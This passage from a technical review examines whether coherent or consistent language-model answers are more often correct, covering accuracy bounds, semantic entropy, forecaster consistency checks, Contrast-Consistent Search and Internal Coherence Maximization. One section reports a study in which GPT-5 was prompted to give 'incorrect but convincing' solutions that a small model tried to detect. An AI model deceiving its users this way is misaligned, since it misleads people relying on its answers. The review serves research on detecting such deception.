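The mismatch can be worse with more questions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that ten yes-or-no questions all have the answer "no", and a 99% chance that each answer is independently "yes" with probability 0.6. The most probable set of answers is all "no", at 1.0%, compared with 0.6% for all "yes". But answering "no" to every question gets 4.1 right on average, while answering "yes" to every question gets 5.9. All "no" is the most probable set because the first scenario puts its entire 1% on that set, while the second spreads its 99% over all 1,024 possible sets.

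Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. The most probable complete prediction of how an RNA molecule folds usually has a tiny chance of being exactly right, so Hamada, Kiryu and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics*, prefer methods that maximize the expected number of correct parts. In machine translation, Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. Stahlberg and Byrne found that it was often blank, in experiments cited in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024).

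Gibbs sampling would be better suited to accuracy if one left β at 1, collected many answer sets, and took the most frequent answer to each question. If the model's probabilities are right, this maximizes the expected number of correct answers. In the sauce example, it would avoid mayonnaise.

### The accuracy guarantee

Suppose someone knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions and looks for a set of answers to all the questions that agrees with them. Many sets agree with all N and are wrong about everything else. Choosing one of these is called overfitting. The usual protection is regularization, which subtracts a penalty for complexity from each candidate's score. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the purpose of preferring simplicity is to make success on the known examples a reliable sign of success on the others, and that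 this doesn't require the truth to be simple.

Qiu and colleagues use description length as the measure of complexity. Let L be the description length of an answer set in bits. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer set satisfies

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on labelled questions| ≤ √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

A set can do well on the labelled questions by luck, and with enough sets, some will. Bounds of this kind typically divide the permitted failure probability δ among the sets in proportion to their prior probability. A less probable set gets a smaller share of δ, so its margin of error must be wider.

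Now choose the set with the highest labelled accuracy after subtracting this margin. If the true answers have description length L*, the chosen set satisfies

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4L* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

Pretraining helps by making the true answers more coherent under the model, which strengthens the guarantee. But even a weak guarantee takes many labels. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the model gives each right answer a probability of 0.9, so the true answers take 152 bits to encode. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is above zero only with more than about 620 labels. Guaranteeing 50%, which is no better than coin flips, would take nearly 2,500 labels, more than there are questions.

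Qiu and colleagues also prove that, among penalties based on description length, the prior closest to the distribution that generated the data gives the best guarantee. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits a code needs when it uses the wrong probabilities. They conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available.

Qiu and colleagues caution that the result concerns only a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases, where log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. In the example of 1,000 questions, δ would have to be far below 2⁻¹⁵². A method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do worse than others on typical problems. They also point out that anyone can weaken a valid bound and call a method optimal for the weakened version. They have not compared coherence with other regularizers on the same task and computing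 budget.

Whether a pretrained model is a good prior also depends on which distribution "generated the data". The model is trained to approximate the distribution of text, so it is a natural prior if accuracy means agreement with that distribution. An accurate answer is then one that people would be likely to write. If accuracy instead means truth, we need a further reason to think that the pretrained model comes closest to the distribution of true answers.

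The guarantee also assumes labels, while the methods it is meant to explain use none. Qiu and colleagues bridge this gap by treating the pretraining data as the labelled examples. By the rules of probability,

log P(new answers | pretraining data) + log P(pretraining data) = log P(new answers and pretraining data)

The second term is fixed, so the new answers that are most coherent under the pretrained model also fit best with the pretraining data. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone is then equivalent to regularized training, provided that the number of new questions roughly matches the effective number of relevant pretraining examples. Their argument relies on two unproved approximations. They say the rest of the paper doesn't depend on the conjecture, but without it the accuracy guarantee doesn't extend to training without labels.

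Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, present a different theory, in which a model moves to the *nearest* coherent one. They count a model as coherent if it answers equivalent questions, such as paraphrases, in the same way. As *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes the result, this move always brings the model closer to the ideal one, provided the ideal one is itself coherent. The geometry is similar to that of the accuracy theorem for credences. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.5 in another, changing both to 0.7 reduces the total squared error by 0.08 whether or not the claim is true. But if the claim is false, the model still gives it a probability of 0.7. The guarantee also covers only a move to the nearest coherent model, whereas Gibbs sampling with a high β searches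 for the most coherent answers, however far they are from the model's original ones.

### Coherent falsehoods

A conspiracy theory can be coherent, so a search for coherence might find one. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most such theories improbable, because they contradict so much of the training text, and that models with stronger reasoning will detect subtler inconsistencies. They add that new observations have historically exposed false ideologies by conflicting with them. This last argument doesn't apply to a model that searches for coherence among its own answers, because it receives no new observations.

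They also state that, for the search to succeed, the true answers must have a shorter description than the average answer set drawn from the model. Otherwise, they say, the accuracy bound guarantees nothing and the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

The search finds the truth only if the true answers are more coherent than every alternative, and this condition does not guarantee that. Suppose the answers that follow from a popular misconception have a joint probability of 0.40, the true answers have 0.30, and thirty other answer sets have 0.01 each. The true answers take 1.7 bits and the average draw takes 3.0, so the condition holds, but the answers that follow from the misconception are still the most coherent.

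The condition isn't necessary either. Suppose there are 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and on each the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. The true answers then take 72 bits to describe on average, the same as a random draw, so the condition fails about half the time. Yet the most coherent set of answers gets 80 right on average, compared with 68 for a random draw. The accuracy bound depends only on the number of labels, δ and the description length of the true answers, not on the average draw.

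How well the reply works therefore depends on how probable pretraining makes particular falsehoods. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all possible errors. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the text would have given it 50%. When the errors followed a single false rule, the share was 49%, and in later runs with models of up to 3 billion parameters it stayed between 49% and 51%.

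The frequency of the systematic errors mattered a great deal. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. With one false rule of a different design, some probability shifted to the correct solution, leaving it with 56%, and Krestnikov could not explain why. These models were trained on little besides the mathematics problems, so the experiments don't show what happens to a falsehood that conflicts with many other things in a large body of text. Qiu and colleagues' reply is plausible for such falsehoods, but much weaker for a misconception that is common, systematic and largely unconnected to anything else.

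Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest a reason why true answers might fit together in a model's probabilities. They propose that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model can then predict text better by tracking how reliable the text has been so far. They tested this with Llama-3-8B on statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This effect should help a search for coherence that starts from mostly correct answers, but hinder one that starts from many errors, because the false statements in its prompt make correct answers less likely.

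### Experiments with coherence

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. One tested whether a weak model could detect deception by a stronger one. GPT-5 solved groups of about five related problems in advanced applied mathematics, sometimes honestly and sometimes under instructions to be "incorrect but convincing". Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, then scored the solutions. When they added up the log probabilities Qwen gave to each solution separately, the deceptive solutions scored higher. When they subtracted this sum from the log of the joint probability of the solutions, the honest ones scored higher.

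The score that worked is the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio, which measures mutual support, whereas the quantity to maximize in Qiu and colleagues' theory is the joint probability. For the sauces, the two measures happen to agree, with ratio scores of 1.74 bits for mayonnaise and 0.51 for mustard and ketchup. In the deception test, they could disagree, because the joint log probability is the sum of the separate log probabilities, which favoured deception, and the mutual-support score, which favoured honesty. Qiu and colleagues don't report which effect was larger.

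They suggest that a liar can make one solution plausible but must contradict related facts elsewhere, and that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. The experiment doesn't establish such a general claim, because GPT-5 produced the deceptive solutions on request, and a liar who applied one false rule consistently might do much better.

A second experiment tested coherence as an objective, using grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K data set and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Each setting had 100 runs, and each run used 100 questions without their correct answers. In each of 40 rounds, the model kept a random part of its current answers in the prompt and answered the remaining questions again. Qiu and colleagues later repeated the experiment and added 200 held-out questions that never entered the prompt. Here is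 the average accuracy at the start and end.

| Share of answers kept each round | Original runs | Later runs, same 100 questions | Later runs, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.9% to 35.6% | 23.3% to 44.9% | 30.5% to 38.1% |
| 45% | 24.9% to 33.6% | 23.3% to 45.1% | 30.8% to 40.2% |
| 65% | 24.9% to 31.9% | 23.3% to 42.5% | 30.4% to 39.7% |
| 85% | 24.9% to 27.7% | 23.3% to 40.4% | 30.5% to 40.0% |

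The gains of 8 to 10 percentage points on held-out questions are good evidence that the procedure does more than adjust answers to fit one another. Qiu and colleagues also report an average peak of 45.9% for the original runs that kept 25% of answers. That figure averages the best round of each run, which nobody could identify without the correct answers.

It is less clear that greater coherence caused the improvement. Keeping more answers in the prompt brings the procedure closer to true Gibbs sampling, but among the original runs, those that kept the most answers improved the least. Those runs also replaced far fewer answers per round, which may explain the difference. Sampling only from the current answers made the runs unstable and sometimes collapsed the variety of answers, so Qiu and colleagues made half the draws from the starting prompt. The model's developer reports 44.4% on GSM8K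 with a different prompt and scoring method, so part of the gain may reflect ability that the starting prompt did not bring out.

To compare priors, Qiu and colleagues had Qwen3 models score eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions. They checked whether the answers were more coherent when they came from models with higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The match between coherence and ratings improved with the size of the scoring model. It improved most for models with pretraining alone, less for those trained to reason, and least for those trained on human preferences. This fits the theory's recommendation of a pretrained prior. But eight models is a small sample, and votes measure what people like, which is an imperfect guide to truth.

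Qiu and colleagues also found that text sometimes became unnatural when the search ran for too many rounds, even when it still scored well on automated tests. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had lost a job, over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, which barely changed. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and two others showed it more weakly. They recommend stopping earlier, using fewer questions or lowering β. Finding the right setting requires a measure of accuracy or readability, which the search for coherence doesn't provide.

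## Observational studies: are more consistent answers more often correct?

Many researchers have measured how consistent and how accurate a model's answers are without training it for either. They compare different questions put to one model, different wordings of one question, or different models.

### Different questions, one model

If a model gives the same answer every time someone asks a question, that answer may be more reliable than one that keeps changing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave this idea its best-known form. They sample ten answers to a question and use a second model to judge which answers imply each other. Those answers go into one cluster, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. The semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the clusters:

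entropy = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. Suppose we ask a model ten times what the drug sotorasib targets. If seven answers are KRAS G12C, which is correct, and three are KRAS G12D, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten agree, it is 0.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one in 79% of random pairings, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignores meaning. The clustering sometimes fails. For instance, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made a correct date look uncertain. More fundamentally, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the method detects only errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model repeats a learned misconception ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it is for a well-known fact.

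How much this limit matters depends on how many errors are stable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from the GPT-4.1 family of models, with 50 answers per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve subsets of the data, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Ding also ran a smaller check on Claude models.

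In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models judge whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement. They asked each of 93 questions twelve times, varying which other statements the prompt listed and which labels it requested. In the table, high agreement means that at least 80% of samples gave the same answer for the science questions, and that all twelve answers matched for the contract questions.

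| Model | Questions | Share with high agreement | Accuracy overall | Accuracy with high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Science | 77% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | Science | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Science | 88% | 58% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Contracts | 77% | 80% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Contracts | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Contracts | 82% | 85% | 92% |

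Answers with high agreement are more accurate in every row, but only by 4 to 14 percentage points. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on about 83% of the science questions where its majority answer was right and 71% of those where it was wrong, so high agreement had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A few of the science questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make agreement look less reliable than it is.

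Errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question are common. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls them self-consistent errors. On the contract questions, they make up 42% to 61% of the three models' wrong or invalid answers, and no vote among the twelve answers could correct them.

The reliability of unanimous answers also varies with the difficulty of the questions. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On the expert-level questions of MedXpertQA, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Someone who sees only eight identical answers can't tell which error rate applies.

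Wang and colleagues then retrieved documents with evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. The model changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones. Evidence from outside the model could thus partly separate right answers from wrong ones, even though all had been unanimous.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves a condition under which agreement guarantees correctness. Suppose no wrong answer ever receives more than 1/L of the probability that the model gives to all wrong answers combined. Then no wrong answer can have more than 1/L of the model's total probability, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, L is 2 and any answer with a share above 50% must be right. If all errors fall on one wrong answer, L is 1 and even a unanimous answer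 can be wrong.

To measure L, they had three models read charts that a program had drawn from known data, each in eight styles. Where a model's most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to a threshold of 67–75%. A threshold set at the median would not be a guarantee, because half of these errors were more concentrated. Measuring L also requires gold labels. Small samples exaggerate agreement too. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent one still gets 64% of eight samples on average.

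Ding's results fit this analysis. In all six comparisons, agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, where errors can scatter over a thousand possible answers, than on the four-option science questions, though the two sets differ in other ways too. Agreement may be a worse predictor when a model reasons before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning concentrates a model's errors. In one comparison using the same 8-billion-parameter model, a more probable answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on.

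### Different wordings of one question

If a question has one right answer and a model answers two wordings of it differently, at least one answer is wrong. If the answers differ on 20% of questions, the average error rate over the two wordings must be at least 10%. As with Potash's two estimates of one probability, disagreement sets a minimum for the error, but answers that always agree could still all be wrong.

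Overall accuracy can hide such changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a question usually changed overall accuracy only modestly, but models switched between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, at rates reaching more than 23%. When Zhang and colleagues added other statements to the prompt, Qwen-3.5-4B changed nine of 90 answers. Four went from wrong to right, four from right to wrong, and one from one wrong label to another, so the total stayed at 68 correct. The new prompt may not have caused these changes, since they occurred on six questions that all also got varying answers when the prompt stayed the same.

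Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answered at least one wording of a question correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. But choosing the wording that produced the right answer requires knowing the right answer.

Researchers can also test consistency by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. When Ding did this with 48 of the science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. So some of the agreement in the original order came from an option's position rather than its content. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gave the same answer in every order on 46% of questions, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 35%. About 18% of these consistent answers were wrong.

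Consistency across different presentations of a question can still be better evidence of correctness than consistency across repeated samples. For all three models Khanbayov and Kurban tested, agreement across redrawn versions of a chart predicted correctness better than agreement among repeated answers to one version. A plausible reason is that some errors recur when a model sees the same chart again but not when the chart is redrawn.

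### Different models

Consistency would be especially useful for judging forecasters, because it can be measured before anyone knows what will happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops ten checks for this purpose. The simplest check is whether the probabilities a model separately gives an event and its negation add up to 1.

Suppose a model answers 0.5 and 0.6. Like Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues score the inconsistency by a guaranteed profit, but with different betting rules. A trader may change each probability and earns the logarithm of the factor by which the change raises the probability of what actually happens. Moving 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.6 to 0.55 earns about 0.01 in total whether or not the event occurs. If p is the model's probability for the event and q its probability for the negation, the largest guaranteed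 profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This score is 0 when p and q add up to 1. A gap of the same size raises the score more when forecasts are near 0 or 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also misses 1 by 0.10, but those forecasts score 0.057.

Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with forecasting accuracy for eight models under various prompts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better, and excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. Average inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on prediction-market questions and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

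The correlation varied widely between checks. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions. For a check that P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B), it was much higher, at 0.92 and 0.71.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even stronger relationship in stock forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models. But several of the models may have been trained on data from the period they were forecasting. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and perfectly coherent, so memorization could account for part of the correlation.

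Other comparisons found no such match between consistency and accuracy. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on the science questions but slightly less accurate. In a smaller set of 30 contract questions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same label every time on 28, and six of those labels were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 25, and one was wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how consistently they answered reworded questions. It found a correlation of 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, and the answers that some weak models gave consistently were mostly wrong.

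A consistency check also can't rank models that all pass it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes reliably, whereas Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini clearly failed the negation check on more than half of their questions. How researchers word and group their questions may explain some of the difference. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all fourteen probabilities in one query instead of separately, its incoherence almost disappeared. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the separate queries increased the incoherence.

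### Making forecasts consistent

General ability probably causes much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models. Paleka and colleagues note that better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They report that error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the same two sets of questions. The correlations for inconsistency were not much higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

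If greater ability makes models both more consistent and more accurate, then making a model more consistent without making it more able may not make it more accurate. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly. The correlation may therefore hold among models that nobody has trained to be consistent but disappear once developers reward consistency, as it does in some of the training runs discussed later.

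Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts without training the model. They had it forecast a question together with its negation or a paraphrase, replaced the answers with the consistent ones that the trader would choose, and repeated this up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks, and they did not reliably become more accurate.

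This doesn't contradict the theorem on accuracy dominance, which guarantees a gain only on the combined score. In the example above, if the event happens, moving its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.30. Changing the negation's probability lowers its squared error from 0.36 to 0.30, so the combined score improves slightly even though the answer to the original question is less accurate.

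*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of adjustment. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast 1,587 real questions and related ones that another model had generated, such as their negations. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score and how far the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes were from adding up to 1.

| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score |
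|---|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −100% | −2.8% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | −100% | +4.0% |
| Averaging ten forecasts per question | −42% | −6.6% |
| Second model, trained on outcomes with a penalty for inconsistency | −86% | −9.3% |
| Second model, trained on outcomes without that penalty | −52% | −9.7% |

The first two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The trained models did best, and removing the penalty for inconsistency did not significantly change their accuracy. Training on outcomes alone still halved the inconsistency, as one would expect if consistency is partly a by-product of accuracy.

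The second model could also read the reasoning behind each of GPT-5.1's forecasts, including evidence from the web searches. When Yuan and colleagues withheld this reasoning and kept the penalty, inconsistency still fell by 82%, but the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on the evidence and arguments behind the forecasts, which a check on the probabilities alone does not use.

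## Experiments that label data by coherence alone

Yuan and colleagues adjusted forecasts that a model had already made. Other researchers have used coherence alone to label a whole data set, then compared the labels with the correct answers. In early experiments, they searched a model's internal activations for something that behaves like truth. In later ones, they searched directly for a coherent set of labels.

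### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called Contrast-Consistent Search. They turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They then record the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each statement. A probe, which is a small classifier, converts these activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the one for the "No" statement, training minimizes the average over all questions of

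(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 for the two statements in a pair have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.2, so training doesn't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues used gold labels to pick the more accurate interpretation and reported its accuracy, although they also describe a way to choose without labels. A probe that only detected whether a statement ends in "Yes" would also achieve the lowest possible loss. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes"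 statement, and do the same for "No". A probe that detected some other property found in only one statement of each pair could still have as low a loss as a probe that detected truth.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that balanced the two possible answers. Probes trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. In one test, the prompt began with several questions followed by wrong answers. This lowered one model's direct-answer accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The activations thus contained information about the right answers that was missing from the model's output.

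### The search for coherent labels

Wen and colleagues published Internal Coherence Maximization in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. As explained earlier, the method looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. Its score for a set of labels is

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other claims and labels) − number of contradictions

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α is a weight that Wen and colleagues first set to 50. They illustrate the score with four statements, for which the labels false, true, false, true are both predictable and consistent. Here is an example of the same form, with made-up probabilities. The claims are 7 + 5 = 11, 7 + 5 = 12, 8 + 6 = 13 and 8 + 6 = 14, and two different answers to one sum cannot both be true.

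| Labels | Probability of each label given the rest | 50 × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The correct labels beat their exact opposites because the model has learned from text how people use the words "true" and "false". Contrast-Consistent Search lacks this information. But marking everything true scores highest of all. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, and even then the penalty of 4 is too small to change that result. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

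The program first labels about eight examples at random. Wen and colleagues found that labelling every example at the start often trapped the search in a poor solution, while starting with no labels gave the model too little information to identify the task. At each step, the program picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the best score. It can also relabel earlier examples to correct mistakes.

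The program keeps any change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score by d points, the program keeps it with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls from 10 as the search goes on. This technique, simulated annealing, lets a search escape from poor solutions early on. For example, adding a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points unless it makes other labels more predictable. The program would keep such a label 59% of the time at the first step, but only about 1% of the time after 2,560 steps.

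### Accuracy against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested the method with pretrained Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. The models judged solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also judged which of two blog posts a man wrote, and which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples for models that learned from each source of labels. The first two columns are baselines that use no such labels.

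| Task | Pretrained model without examples | Contrast-Consistent Search | GPT-4o's labels | Coherent labels | Gold or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (gold) |
| Author gender | about 65 | not reported | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 (gold) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

Coherent labels came within about a point of gold labels on the first three tasks. Wen and colleagues first suspected that they had trained on the real answers by accident. They reran the experiments with the answers deleted from the files, and one of the researchers replicated the findings on another model, using separate code.

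The blog posts are the most striking case because the human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The pretrained model could already recognize a pattern that people mostly miss, and the search elicited that ability. On Alpaca, each human label is one person's opinion, while the test compares the model with the majority opinion of four people. Coherent labels therefore predicted a panel's opinion better than one person's labels did.

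Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned it. In the prompt, they asked only which poem was better. The labels matched the person's preference no better than chance. They conclude that the method works only for concepts that are salient, meaning that the model already represents them strongly and connects them with the task. A search for coherence will settle on some notion of a good poem, but the coherence score does not favor this person's notion over others.

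In the largest experiment, reported in the 2025 version, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant. They used the method to label about 6,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that model to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 pairs. The final reward model trained on these labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. An assistant trained with the final model won 60% of comparisons against an assistant trained with the human-label model. Another reward model judged the comparisons, so the win rate measures preference, not truth. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer, won 92% against the same human-label assistant.

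The revised paper uses Claude 4 Sonnet for the assistant. Because a single example can be thousands of tokens long, it introduces a version of the method that doesn't need to fit all the examples into one prompt. The program splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, has that model relabel the part left out, and resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction. This version relies on repeated relabelling to make the labels more predictable, without ever calculating the score.

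A reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained using 5,000 unlabelled pairs averaged 79% on RewardBench. It beat a model trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two of the hardest parts of the test, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Claude 4 Sonnet could apparently learn something from human labels that a search through its existing knowledge did not find.

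### What produced the gain

The method may have come close to gold-label accuracy for reasons other than coherence. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of its components. For each simpler method, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's accuracy and gold-label accuracy it closed. For example, if the model scores 50% without examples and 70% with gold labels, a method that reaches 64% closes 70% of the gap.

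| Method | Share of gap recovered with labels in the prompt | Share recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated relabelling with consistency enforced | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Wen and colleagues reported that Internal Coherence Maximization recovered about 95–97% on the three tasks with gold labels. The comparison is rough because prompts and training details differed, but it suggests that the more elaborate search accounts for little of the result.

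Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but they can show a pretrained model what kind of question to expect and that it should reply "True" or "False". On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with gold labels in its prompt. On GSM8K, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points. Accuracy didn't exceed 61% with more random labels, but it reached about 68% with gold labels, so some of the improvement on GSM8K depended on the labels being right.

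Wen and colleagues' original prompts ended in a space, which may have lowered the models' starting accuracy. Llama models usually process a space together with the word that follows it, so after text that ends in a space they mostly predict a number. Shrivastava and colleagues found that removing the space raised accuracy slightly without examples and more with random labels. On the blog posts, they measured 75% without examples instead of 65%, and 78% with gold labels instead of 80%. This reduced the gap to be closed from 15 points to 3, although they are unsure how much of the difference came from the prompt.

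The best simple method tested was consistent bootstrapping. The model labels some examples, the program repairs the contradictions, and the corrected labels go into the prompt for the next batch. The repairs use outside knowledge, since someone has to specify which claims answer the same question and which answers conflict. They also make the task easier. Suppose a model gives a correct solution a probability of 0.8 and an incorrect one 0.7. If it judges them separately, it marks both true. If it may mark only one true, it chooses the more probable one, and both labels are correct. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the model's initial labels, with these repairs but no further search for coherence, almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels.

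In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues say the rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers to one question can't both be correct. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the experiments actually applied a rule based on the gold labels, so it used more than outside knowledge of the questions. Answers to a question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the gold label "false", so the rule requires the model to label them all true or all false. A model that is sure London is wrong therefore gets the other three right without having to judge them.

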